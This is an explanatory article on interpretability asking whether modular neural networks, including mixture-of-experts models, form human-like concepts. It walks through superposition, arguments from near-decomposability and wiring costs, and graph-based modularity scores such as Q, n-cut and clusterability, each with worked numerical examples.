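# Do modular neural networks form more human-like concepts, and how is their modularity measured?

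## What are modules and human-like concepts in a neural network?

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules written by a programmer. Neural networks recognise faces, translate text and run chatbots. It is fairly easy to measure how well they do these things, but much harder to work out how they do them, because a network's knowledge is stored in millions or billions of adjustable, unlabelled numbers.

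A neural network is modular when it divides into parts that work largely on their own, as a car divides into an engine, brakes and a gearbox. If the parts also stored concepts separately and in forms that people recognise, an engineer could inspect or repair them one at a time. Whether modular networks do this is an empirical question, but it is hard to answer because researchers use both "modular" and "human-like" in several senses. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, found no universally agreed definition of modularity across the fields that use the word. These fields share only the idea that a modular thing breaks down into smaller things.

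### How a network stores a concept

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron, a small calculation that turns several numbers into one. Each incoming number arrives over a connection that has a weight. The neuron multiplies each number by its connection's weight, adds up the results and usually passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, each feeding the next. Training adjusts the weights, which make up most of the network's parameters (its adjustable numbers), until the outputs are good. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Every layer produces a list of activations for each token, and at the end the model predicts the next token.

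The simplest way for a network to store a concept is to give it its own neuron. For example, many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, are monosemantic, meaning that each responds to one recognisable thing, such as a curve at a certain angle. A concept can also be a pattern across many neurons. The activations of two neurons mark a point on a plane, and those of a thousand neurons mark a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A concept can be a direction in that space that doesn't line up with any single neuron.

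Researchers can tell the two cases apart with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect a concept from activations alone. As *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) explains, a probe that reads one neuron will do well if the network has concentrated the concept in that neuron. If the concept is spread across dozens of neurons, the probe becomes accurate only as it reads more of them.

Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two that Dreyer and colleagues found in ResNet50, another image classifier. One fired for lipstick and wild boars, and the other for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks.

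Why would training produce anything so untidy? The best-known answer comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, and a small example shows how it works. Suppose a network must store three concepts, *lipstick*, *boar* and *clock*, in two neurons. With one neuron per concept there is room for two. But a plane has room for three arrows at 120 degrees to one another:

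- lipstick: (1, 0)
- boar: (−0.5, 0.87)
- clock: (−0.5, −0.87)

A picture of lipstick alone sets the two neurons to (1, 0). The next layer reads the concepts back out by measuring how far that point lies along each arrow, which gives 1 for lipstick and −0.5 for each of the other two. ReLU turns the negative values into zero, so the readout is perfect. It becomes inaccurate when concepts appear together. Lipstick plus boar puts the neurons at (0.5, 0.87), and the readout gives 0.5 for each instead of 1. All three together cancel out to (0, 0), the same as an empty picture. The scheme therefore works as long as the concepts rarely appear together, as is presumably the case for lipstick and wild boars.

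This is called superposition, which means storing more concepts than there are neurons by using overlapping directions of activity. As a result, both neurons in the example are polysemantic. The first changes for all three concepts, and the second goes up for boars and down for clocks.

Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce such arrangements on its own. They trained tiny networks to compress artificial concepts into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. When many concepts were active at once, a network with room for two kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was rarely active, the network stored extra ones despite the interference between them. Five equally important concepts, each present 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon. Networks without the ReLU step never stored extra concepts because they couldn't filter out the interference.

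Those were toy networks with invented data, and it is unsettled how far the account applies to large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still treats superposition in such models as a hypothesis and notes that polysemantic neurons do not establish it. In the two-neuron picture, for example, the network could store only two concepts, along arrows at right angles to each other but tilted 45 degrees from the neurons. Both neurons would then respond to both concepts, even though the arrows do not overlap and the readout is always perfect.

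Some neurons seem polysemantic only because they respond to a word that has several senses. A neuron that fires for both river banks and financial banks may be tracking the word "bank", and *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) found that most neurons shared between two senses of a word were of this kind. Individual neurons can also be useful for explaining how a network carries out a task. The units and connections that carry out one task are called a circuit. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a language model made its verbs agree with their subjects. The usual alternative to studying neurons is to use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few directions from a very long list. Arora, Wu and colleagues compared the two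 and found that descriptions in terms of neurons were just as compact.

### Modules by design, by wiring and by job

A module is a group of a network's units that works largely independently of the rest. Independence could refer to the designer's plan, the connections between units, or what the units do, and a network can be modular in one of these senses but not in another.

A network has architectural modularity if its designer divides it into parts before training. It has structural modularity if connections are strong within groups of units and weak between them. To find such groups, Amer and Maul (2019), in *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks*, treat the network as a graph, with neurons as dots and connections as lines, and look for clusters. Functional specialisation means that different parts of the network handle different tasks or kinds of input.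 *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes this as a particular function that "consistently recruits only a sub-component of the system". Structural modularity and functional specialisation each have several competing measures.

*Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025) shows that a network can have architectural and structural modularity without much functional specialisation. The experiment used a network made of two modules of 25 neurons each. Each module saw one of two handwritten digits, and the right answer depended on recognising a digit and on whether the two digits were both odd, both even or mixed. When the modules shared about a ninth of the possible cross-connections, the network rated as very modular on a standard wiring score, but the modules specialised only weakly. One would expect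 each module to specialise almost entirely in its own digit, because in principle the two needed to exchange only a single bit of information.

Hypothetical changes to the same network give the other combinations. If every cross-connection were filled in at full strength, the network would still have two groups by design, but its wiring would no longer separate them, so it would have architectural modularity without structural modularity. If training started with fifty neurons in one undivided pool and pruned the connections until two clusters remained, the network would have structural modularity that nobody designed, and the clusters would not necessarily do different jobs. If all fifty neurons stayed in one fully connected pool, but half mattered only for the first digit and half only for the second, the network would be functionally specialised without architectural or structural modularity.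 *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) reports something like this last case, with largely separate sets of neurons for different kinds of task in language models that have no built-in modules.

To test whether neurons matter for a task, researchers use ablation: they disable the neurons or replace their activity, then check which tasks the network does worse on. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, give the example of a neuron that detects dogs. Disabling it should make the network worse at recognising dogs but not at other tasks. Selectivity is the degree to which an ablation harms the intended task and spares the others. Researchers also compare the result with a null model, a random baseline that shows what score to expect by chance. If disabling fifty randomly chosen neurons harms dog recognition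 as much as disabling the fifty supposed dog neurons, the ablation gives no evidence that the supposed dog neurons are special.

A specialised part of a network need not be a set of neurons. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied networks in which they could not separate two tasks by disabling neurons, because each set of neurons served both. They could separate the tasks by disabling selected directions of activity. Like the 45-degree arrows above, these directions did not line up with individual neurons. A failure to find specialised neurons is therefore weak evidence that a network has no specialised parts.

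### A mixture-of-experts layer

The most common form of architectural modularity in language models is the mixture-of-experts layer. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with groups of smaller sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each token. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that such models can use as little as 2–15% of their parameters on a given input, so a model can grow very large without a matching increase in the computation needed to run it.

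The layer works as follows. A token arrives as a list of activations, x. A small component, the router, computes a score for each expert and converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. (The conversion, known as softmax, raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total.) The layer then keeps the k experts with the highest weights, runs them on x, multiplies each expert's output by its weight and adds up the results:

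y = Σ gᵢ(x) Eᵢ(x)

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, gᵢ(x) is the weight the router gives it, and the sum is over only the selected experts. Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 2, and the router's scores for a token are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The weights are then about 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. Experts one and two run, and the layer's output is 0.64 E₁(x) + 0.24 E₂(x). Experts three and four don't run for this token, but they may run for the next one. Later mixture-of-experts layers have their own routers and select experts separately. This layer's routing sparsity, the number of active experts divided by the total, is 2/4, or 0.5. A smaller ratio means sparser routing. Real layers typically have between 8 and 128 experts. Some designs add shared experts, which *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) defines as experts that run on every token regardless of the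 router's selection.

The name "expert" is misleading, because nothing in the formula assigns any expert a subject. The router and the experts learn together from the same errors, and they can settle on any division of work that lowers the error. Without a constraint, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts and leave the others undertrained, so developers usually add a penalty that pushes it to spread tokens evenly. The penalty doesn't specify what kind of tokens each expert should handle. *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) tested modular systems on artificial tasks with a known set of underlying rules. Modules that learned their own division of labour matched the rules less well than modules given the correct division from the start, and the gap widened as the number of rules grew. Lasy and colleagues argue that an expert in a mixture-of-experts language model typically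 handles a scattered assortment of narrow topics, much as a polysemantic neuron does.

### What would count as human-like

The first sense of "human-like" is nameable. A nameable concept is an internal unit or direction whose activity a short human description predicts. For example, if a neuron is described as "fires on the names of cities", a person or another model should be able to use that description to predict where in a new text the neuron will be active. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) ran this test on all 307,200 neurons of the language model GPT-2. A newer model, GPT-4, wrote a description of each neuron and then tried to predict the neuron's activity from it. Just over 1,000 neurons, around a third of one percent, scored 0.8 or better, where 1 is a perfect match. Some of the low scores were due to GPT-4's limitations, since people wrote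 better explanations than it did. But OpenAI also raised the possibility that some neurons stand for a single concept that humans have no word for, which would make them monosemantic but not nameable.

A good score for a unit's description means little without a null model to compare it with. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a public collection of test snippets, nearly all of which centred on the token where the unit was most active. A rule that ignored the description and always predicted activity on the middle token reached an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activity. On passages without this positional cue, an automated scorer reached 0.33 with the true descriptions and 0.01 with shuffled ones. That gap is much better evidence that the descriptions carry information than a high score on the centred snippets.

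Similarity alignment, the second sense, is agreement between a network and people on which things are alike. Measuring it doesn't require anyone to name a concept. Researchers ask people how similar pairs of pictures are, measure how close the network's activations are for the same pairs, and compare the two sets of numbers. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) reviews many such studies, including Peterson and colleagues (2018), who found significant correlations between people's judgements and the final layers of image classifiers.

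A network can be human-like in one of these ways and not the other. For example, a network could have one neuron that responds only to cats, another only to dogs and a third only to trucks. All three neurons would be nameable, but if the network's activations for a cat were as far from those for a dog as from those for a truck, its similarities would not match people's, since people see cats as more like dogs. Conversely, rotating a network's activation space preserves all the distances, and therefore its similarity alignment, but turns nameable neurons into mixtures.

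The third sense, a human-like division of labour, is about the network's large-scale organisation. Neuroscientists have identified brain networks that specialise in language, in formal reasoning such as mathematics and logic, in reasoning about physical objects, and in working out what other people think and feel. A model would resemble the brain in this respect if tasks that share a brain network in people also relied on the same neurons in the model, and if ablating those neurons harmed that family of tasks but not the other three. Han and colleagues looked for both conditions across 46 tasks. Specialisation alone isn't enough, because a model could divide its work in ways the brain doesn't, such as keeping one set of neurons for punctuation and another for rare words. A model could also meet both conditions even if no single neuron in it meant anything a person could put into words.

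Human-like behaviour, such as talking sensibly about boars, is only indirect evidence that a model has human-like concepts. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this by comparing two small networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each takes in the coordinates of a pixel and outputs its colour. One came from Picbreeder, an open-ended process that evolves networks in small steps, and the other learned to copy the finished picture by conventional training. Because such a network only ever handles the pixels of one image, its complete behaviour can be shown in a single picture, and so can the activity of each neuron inside it. The two networks produced matching outputs but differed radically inside. The evolved network built the skull from fairly clean, reusable parts, while the trained one had split single regularities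 into disconnected pieces and tangled these up with one another.

A network that draws one skull is very different from a language model, and Kumar and colleagues offer the extension to large models as a hypothesis. Other research also supports the general point. In the studies that Muttenthaler and colleagues review, improving a model's performance did not reliably bring its similarity judgements closer to people's, and the better object-recognition models often agreed with people less.

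## Why expect modular networks to form concepts that people recognise?

A network can perform well without human-like concepts, so it isn't obvious why dividing it into modules would help it form them. The arguments that it should help come from several fields and don't all support the same conclusion. Some would apply equally to networks without modules.

### Weakly coupled parts are easier to study

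The oldest argument is about complex systems in general. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, argued that systems made of weakly linked parts are easier to build and to understand.

Simon imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, to show why modular systems are easier to build. Their watches have 1,000 parts each. Tempus has to assemble a watch in one go, because an unfinished one falls to pieces when he puts it down to answer the phone. Hora makes stable assemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger assembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, which makes 111 jobs of ten steps each. Suppose there is a 1% chance of the phone ringing at each step. Completing n steps in a row without an interruption then takes ((1/0.99)ⁿ − 1)/0.01 steps on average. That is about 2.3 million steps for Tempus. Hora needs 10.6 steps for each job and about 1,200 for the whole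 watch, so Tempus takes roughly 2,000 times as long. (Simon's own, rougher estimate was 4,000.) Simon thought that evolution works in a similar way, and that most complex systems in nature have stable sub-assemblies because systems without them never had time to form.

Such systems are easier to understand because they are nearly decomposable: interactions within each part are strong, and interactions between parts are weak but not negligible. Simon's example is a building in which thick walls separate the rooms and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Every cubicle starts at a different temperature. After a few hours, each room has reached an even temperature, almost regardless of the other rooms. The rooms' temperatures then converge over several days, and one thermometer per room is enough to predict the changes without tracking each cubicle.

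Applied to neural networks, the argument runs as follows:

1. A network with structural modularity is nearly decomposable.
2. In a nearly decomposable system, each part can be studied almost on its own, and a short summary captures its effect on the rest.
3. So people can understand a modular network one part at a time.

The second premise is the problem. It holds for heat flow, where a small leak between rooms has a small effect. In an introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, the philosopher Paul Cilliers called this assumption a little optimistic, because the links that cut across a complex system are nonlinear and have unpredictable effects. Neural networks are nonlinear too. In a mixture-of-experts layer, for example, a tiny change in the router's scores can replace one expert with another.

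Even if the argument from near-decomposability works, it would give an engineer parts that can be examined separately, which is useful, but it would not make what those parts compute recognisable. Temperature is a useful summary of a room partly because people already have the concept. Near-decomposability therefore makes nameable concepts easier to find if they exist, but it gives no reason to expect similarity alignment or a human-like division of labour. Simon also raised the possibility that the world looks hierarchical because we fail to notice the parts that aren't, and the same doubt applies to anyone searching a network for modules.

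### Different learners may settle on the same concepts

The natural abstraction hypothesis, if true, would supply the missing link to human concepts. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth set it out in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). It combines three claims:

- **Abstractability:** for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system itself.
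- **Human-compatibility:** these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence:** many different kinds of learner arrive at approximately the same summaries.

Wentworth's standard example is a box of bouncing balls. Any small uncertainty about the balls' positions grows with each collision, until the starting positions are no help in predicting later ones. The total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same. A person, an alien or a neural network trying to predict how the box affects its surroundings would have little else to use, so all three should end up with the same few quantities. Similarly, a gear contains a huge number of jostling atoms, but it affects the rest of the gearbox only through its angle of rotation.

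None of this involves modules. Researchers building on Wentworth's work added them in a proposal they admitted was naive, guessing that a network's abstractions may literally be information-processing modules inside it. The full argument is that the world has natural summaries, that people and capable networks both learn them, and that a network keeps each one in its own module. If all three claims are true, the modules will correspond to concepts people recognise.

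An early simulation supported abstractability. It measured the information shared by two distant neighbourhoods, each of 110 variables, in a random network of linked variables. According to a summary in the comments on Wentworth's post, the shared information had only about 3 to 10 dimensions. But the simulation could not test human-compatibility, because people have no everyday concepts for parts of a random network.

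Other commenters doubted that useful summaries are unique. One gave the example of traditional Polynesian navigators, who imagine a third island while sailing between two others and track its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took the third island for an emergency refuge, because their own concepts came from maps drawn as if from above. Both sets of concepts work for navigating the same sea. Wentworth replied to such objections that minds can differ in which abstractions they use (people on a tropical island may have no concept of snow), but that natural abstractions are roughly discrete, so two people who both have an intuitive notion of snow will have the same one. This seems plausible for snow and trees, but much less so for justice, which, as another commenter pointed out, probably depends on our social instincts and evolutionary history as well as on the thing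 being described.

Any convergence between people and today's networks could also have a simpler explanation. A network that learns to predict English captions for photographs has to pick up the concepts of English speakers, whether or not those concepts are natural in Wentworth's sense.

The main problem for the question of modularity, though, is that the hypothesis applies to all capable learners. If it is true, a dense model should learn human concepts as readily as a modular one. We could then expect some similarity alignment in both, since learners with the same concepts tend to group things in similar ways, but we would have no reason to expect more of it in modular networks. Modular networks would differ only if the guess about modules were also right, because each concept would then have a separate place where someone could find and name it. That guess has the least support. In the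 two-neuron example of superposition, *lipstick*, *boar* and *clock* are all human concepts, but none of them has its own module.

### Cheap wiring and changing goals

Wentworth mentioned goals that vary in modular ways as one promising lead on which systems learn which abstractions. The idea comes from Kashtan and Alon (2005), who evolved small networks in simulation. In one task, a network takes input from a "retina" of eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, where certain patterns count as objects. The goal switches between reporting whether there are objects on both sides and whether there is an object on either side. Both versions share the same two sub-problems, detecting an object on the left and detecting one on the right.

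Networks evolved under these changing goals became modular and adapted faster than those evolved under a fixed goal, which became non-modular. This is because a network with separate left and right detectors only has to change how it combines their outputs when the goal switches, whereas a non-modular network may have to change nearly everything.

However, Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015) note in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and can fail in other types of network. It is also unclear how often natural environments change in this modular way.

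In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) found a cause of modularity that works even when the goal never changes. They used the same retina with the fixed goal of detecting objects on both sides. In one set of 50 runs, selection favoured accuracy alone. In another 50, it also favoured shorter wiring, measured as the sum of the squared lengths of a network's connections. Accuracy remained the stronger pressure, because wiring length affected selection only a quarter of the time.

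After 25,000 generations, the networks with a wiring cost had a median modularity score of 0.42, compared with 0.18 for the others. (The score, called Q, is higher when more connections fall inside groups than would be expected by chance.) The networks with a wiring cost were also slightly more accurate. Clune and colleagues then took networks that had mastered the task and switched the goal to detecting an object on either side. Those with a wiring cost adapted in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

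In 56% of the runs with a wiring cost, the left and right inputs ended up in different modules, which never happened without the cost. In 39% of the runs with the cost, one unit answered the left-hand question perfectly and another did the same for the right. Both units match concepts that people can name. The first, for example, is active exactly when there is an object on the left. None of the networks selected for accuracy alone had such a pair.

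This is the best evidence in this group of arguments, because modular and non-modular networks faced the same task and only the modular ones reliably developed recognisable parts. But the experimenters had chosen a task with two nameable halves. Clune and colleagues also tried a task that doesn't divide, reporting whether any four pixels were on. Penalising wiring still made the networks more modular, though less than on the divisible task. The indivisible task had no named sub-problems for the modules to match. One module might, for example, have kept a partial tally of five pixels, which someone could describe but nobody would call a concept. Even on the divisible task, most of the networks penalised for wiring lacked a pair of perfect detectors. The networks were also tiny, with at most 23 units including the inputs, and they evolved by random mutation, whereas ordinary training adjusts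 weights to reduce errors.

The later experiments have a similar limitation. Ellefsen and colleagues simulated animals that had to learn which foods were poisonous in summer and which in winter, as the seasons alternated. Networks with a wiring cost were more modular, learned faster and forgot less when the season changed. But summer and winter foods reached the network through separate inputs, so the experimenters had already made the division that was meant to emerge in the modules. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, found that a wiring cost also leads to modules within modules. Without the cost, these nested modules did not form even when the task was hierarchical.

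The need to limit wiring could also be a reason to expect a human-like division of labour. Connections use up a brain's resources, and several studies suggest that evolution has kept the total length of the brain's wiring close to a minimum. If a network had the same limits on wiring and the same tasks as a brain, it might divide the work in the same way. The tasks would have to match because limiting wiring favours modules of some kind without determining what they do. *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Salatiello, 2026), one of the strongest recent statements of the case for modularity, treats the choice of modules as a separate problem. Because good modular designs are hard to find, Salatiello proposes studying the brain to learn which functions the modules should have.

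### Less competition for each neuron

The argument from superposition applies to networks with sparse routing. If a module handles only some of the inputs, it should need fewer concepts, and those concepts should be less likely to share neurons. The neurons should then be closer to monosemantic, meaning that each responds to a single concept.

Splitting a network into modules doesn't by itself reduce the number of concepts each neuron has to store, and it can increase it. Suppose 400 neurons must store 1,000 concepts, or 2.5 per neuron. Now split the neurons into four modules of 100, with a router that sends each input to one module. If the router sorts inputs perfectly by concept, each module has to store 250 concepts in 100 neurons, which is still 2.5 per neuron. If it sends inputs to modules at random, each module has to store all 1,000 concepts, or ten per neuron.

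The argument depends on one of two other facts. The first is that sorting inputs makes each concept more common in the module that stores it. If a concept appears in 1% of all inputs, and those inputs all go to a module that receives a quarter of the total, the concept appears in 4% of that module's inputs. It will coincide with other concepts more often, so sharing neurons will cause more errors and training should lead to less sharing. (The module might also drop its less important concepts, as Elhage and colleagues' networks did.) The second fact is that sparse routing reduces computation, so a developer can use many more neurons in total. With 1,600 neurons instead of 400, every concept could have its own.

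The benefit therefore depends heavily on how well real routers sort inputs, which experiments on mixture-of-experts models can test. If experts handle scattered assortments of narrow topics, as Lasy and colleagues argue, the benefit could be modest. Even good sorting would produce monosemantic neurons, and people could not necessarily name what those neurons represent. The argument doesn't apply to similarity alignment, which doesn't depend on whether concepts line up with single neurons.

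### Concepts that don't fit into modules

Some concepts cut across any sensible division into modules. A language model with one module for medicine and another for law would need plurals, negation and cause and effect in both. It could store a copy of each concept in every module, or put them in a shared part that all the modules depend on. Simon met the same problem in economics. Most industries trade heavily with only a few others, so an economy is nearly decomposable, but consumers buy from almost all of them, and Simon had to treat consumption as an exception. Studying a network's modules separately becomes less useful as the number of such exceptions grows.

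Sharing can also be more efficient. The same edge detector is useful for recognising dogs and trucks, and a network that builds it twice wastes neurons. Clune and colleagues accept the usual view that the best possible non-modular design tends to outperform the best possible modular one. They argue, however, that neither evolution nor training finds the best possible design, and that a modular network can be easier to improve because a change to one part is less likely to break another.

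That answer explains how selection could favour modular networks in their simulations, but it doesn't show that ordinary training will make networks more modular. When Clune and colleagues searched for good solutions to the retina task, they found perfect networks at every level of modularity, so selecting for accuracy alone would not favour the modular ones. Standard training of language models doesn't penalise long connections either, so the pressure would have to come from something else. Salatiello suggests that learning many tasks at once may act on a network much as changing goals did in Kashtan and Alon's simulations.

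## How can modularity be measured from a network's connections?

Clune and colleagues measured structural modularity with a score called Q, which let them report that a penalty on wiring made their networks more modular. Such scores can be computed from a network's weights alone. A researcher turns the network into a graph, divides the graph into groups, scores the division and compares the score with what would be expected by chance. Choices at each step can change the result.

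### Turning a network into a graph

*Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) treats a network as a graph in which every neuron, including the inputs and outputs, is a node. An edge joins two neurons in adjacent layers if the weight between them isn't zero. The edge's strength is the absolute value of the weight, so weights of −3 and 3 give equally strong edges. In convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, each node is a channel, meaning all the neurons that apply the same filter.

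Ignoring the sign of a weight makes sense if the question is whether one neuron affects another at all, which is the reason Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) give in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*. *Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the signs. It subtracts Q for the negative weights from Q for the positive weights, so suppression between neurons counts against grouping them together.

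The graph also leaves out biases, the constants that neurons add to their weighted inputs. A neuron with a large enough negative bias never becomes active, so its connections have no effect, but they are still counted in the graph.

### Three scores for one small layer

Suppose four input neurons connect to four output neurons. Inputs 1 and 2 form group A with outputs 1 and 2, and the other four neurons form group B. Weights within a group are 3 and weights between groups are 1:

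| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | Output 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Input 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The weights add up to 32, of which 24 lies inside the groups and 8 crosses between them.

Q, which Newman and Girvan introduced in 2004, measures how far the weight inside groups exceeds what chance would put there. *A Survey of Community Detection from an Operations Research Perspective* (2026) gives it in this form:

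Q = Σ (eₖ − aₖ²)

Here eₖ is the share of the total weight that lies inside group k, and aₖ is the share of edge ends, counted by weight, that belong to group k. If the ends paired up at random, a share aₖ² of the weight would fall inside the group. In the example, each group contains 12 of the 32 units of weight and half of the ends, so Q = 2 × (0.375 − 0.25) = 0.25.

The normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how much of each group's weight leaks out, so a lower score means a more modular network:

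n-cut = Σ (weight leaving group k) / (total weight attached to group k's neurons)

Each neuron in the example has weights that add up to 8, so a group of four has a total of 32, with edges inside the group counted twice, once at each end. A weight of 8 leaves each group, so the n-cut is 8/32 + 8/32 = 0.5. Filan and colleagues explain the n-cut in terms of probability. If you pick a group at random, and then pick one of its edge ends with probability proportional to the edge's weight, the chance that the edge leads out of the group is the n-cut divided by the number of groups, which is 0.25 here.

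*Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks* (Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler clusterability score, C, which is the sum of the squared weights inside groups divided by the sum of all squared weights. The eight in-group weights of 3 contribute 8 × 9 = 72 and the eight cross-group weights of 1 contribute 8, so C = 72/80 = 0.9. This is higher than the 75% of total weight that lies inside the groups because squaring makes large weights count for more.

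| Score | More modular if | In-group 3, cross-group 1 | All weights equal | No cross-group weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q | higher | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| n-cut | lower | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| C | higher | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 |

Q and the n-cut are closely related. When k groups have equal total weight, Q = 1 − 1/k − n-cut/k. *Unifying equivalences across unsupervised learning, network science, and imaging/network neuroscience* (2025) shows more generally that, for a fixed number of groups, finding the lowest n-cut is the same as maximising a version of Q that divides each group's contribution by the group's total weight.

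C differs more, because it has no correction for chance. Its chance level is 1/k if the k groups are the same size, but a division that puts almost every neuron in one group scores close to 1 on any network. Golechha and colleagues rejected Q partly because it assumes that every weight is 0 or 1. The formula they give does assume this, but there is a standard version for real-valued weights.

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, used the real-valued version on small game-playing networks and found that the groups with the highest Q spanned too few layers. They attribute this to the layered wiring and to inputs that connect to almost everything. Q's null model doesn't account for layers. In the example, it assigns an expected weight of 1 between inputs 1 and 2, which the architecture doesn't allow to connect. Soligo and colleagues therefore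 proposed a score called isolation, which divides the weight inside a group by the sum of the weight inside and the weight leaving, then averages over groups. The example's isolation is 12/20, or 0.6. The same small layer can score 0.25, 0.5, 0.6 or 0.9 depending on the measure, so figures from papers that use different measures aren't comparable.

### Finding the groups

In a trained network, nobody knows the groups in advance. Even the eight neurons of the example can be split in two in 127 ways, and for a network of a thousand neurons it is hopeless to try every split. Filan and colleagues used spectral clustering, a fast method that looks for a division with a low n-cut:

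1. Write the edge strengths in a square table, A, with a row and a column for every neuron. Add up each row to get the neuron's total weight, and put the totals on the diagonal of a second table, D.
2. Compute the normalised Laplacian, L = I − D⁻¹A, where I is the identity matrix. If every neuron has a number attached to it, multiplying by L gives the difference between each neuron's number and the weighted average of its neighbours' numbers.
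3. Find the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. An eigenvector is a set of numbers, one per neuron, that L merely multiplies by a constant, the eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is small, strongly connected neurons have similar numbers.
4. Treat each neuron's k numbers as coordinates, and sort the resulting points into k groups with k-means. This algorithm assigns each point to the nearest of k centres, moves each centre to the middle of its points, and repeats.

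In the example, the first eigenvector gives every neuron the number 1. Neighbours all have the same number, so the eigenvalue is 0. The second eigenvector gives 1 to every neuron in group A and −1 to every neuron in group B. The numbers of a group A neuron's neighbours average (6 × 1 + 2 × −1)/8 = 0.5, which differs from the neuron's own number by 0.5, so the eigenvalue is 0.5. The coordinates are (1, 1) for group A and (1, −1) for group B, so k-means separates the two groups easily.

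Spectral clustering returns k groups for any network, even a random one, and because it searches for good groups, it will usually find some that look better than chance. A raw score therefore means little until it is compared with the score from running the same search on a null model.

### Are trained networks more clustered than chance?

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of Filan and colleagues' research, was a first attempt to find out. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons and were each trained on one of three sets of small images: handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (Fashion-MNIST), or photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10). Pruning then set 90% of the weights to zero. The researchers split each network into four groups and compared its n-cut with those of 320 copies whose weights had been shuffled within each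 layer. Shuffling preserves the number of zeros and the mix of large and small weights, so any difference in n-cut comes from how training arranged the weights.

All ten Fashion-MNIST networks had a lower n-cut than every one of their 320 shuffles. Seven of the ten MNIST networks did too, but only one of the ten CIFAR-10 networks. Five of the CIFAR-10 networks were *less* clusterable than all their shuffles. (They were also bad at the task, with an accuracy of about 42%.)

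Dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons during training, had a large effect on modularity. All the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks trained with dropout were more modular than every shuffled version of themselves, as were nine of the ten CIFAR-10 networks. This is surprising because dropout should encourage each neuron to draw on many others, which would blur any groups.

The 2021 version used 12 groups and 50 shuffles. Its averages for MNIST separate the effects of pruning and dropout:

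| Training | n-cut | n-cut of shuffles |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.02 | 10.17 |
| Pruning | 8.88 | 9.18 |
| Pruning and dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 |

Most of the improvement from pruning also appears in the shuffled copies, so it comes from the number of zeros rather than their positions. The further improvement from dropout doesn't appear in the shuffled copies, which suggests that dropout changes the arrangement.

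Other kinds of network gave less consistent results. None of the 40 pruned small convolutional networks beat all their shuffles. On CIFAR-10, a larger convolutional network reliably beat all its shuffles only with both dropout and pruning. Six well-known classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each beat at least 99 of 100 shuffles, but sometimes by very little. ResNet-50, for example, had an n-cut of 4.13, while its shuffles averaged 4.19.

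Beating the shuffles shows that a network is more modular than chance, but not that it is very modular. An n-cut of 8.35 with 12 groups means that an edge picked by the lottery above leads out of its group about 70% of the time, compared with 77% for the shuffles. The 2020 version itself called its networks "rather monolithic" in absolute terms. Golechha and colleagues found even less structure in Pythia-70m, a small language model. Its C was 0.60 with two groups, where chance is 0.50, and 0.24 with four groups, where chance is 0.25. (They also trained networks to raise C; whether the resulting groups specialised is a separate question.)

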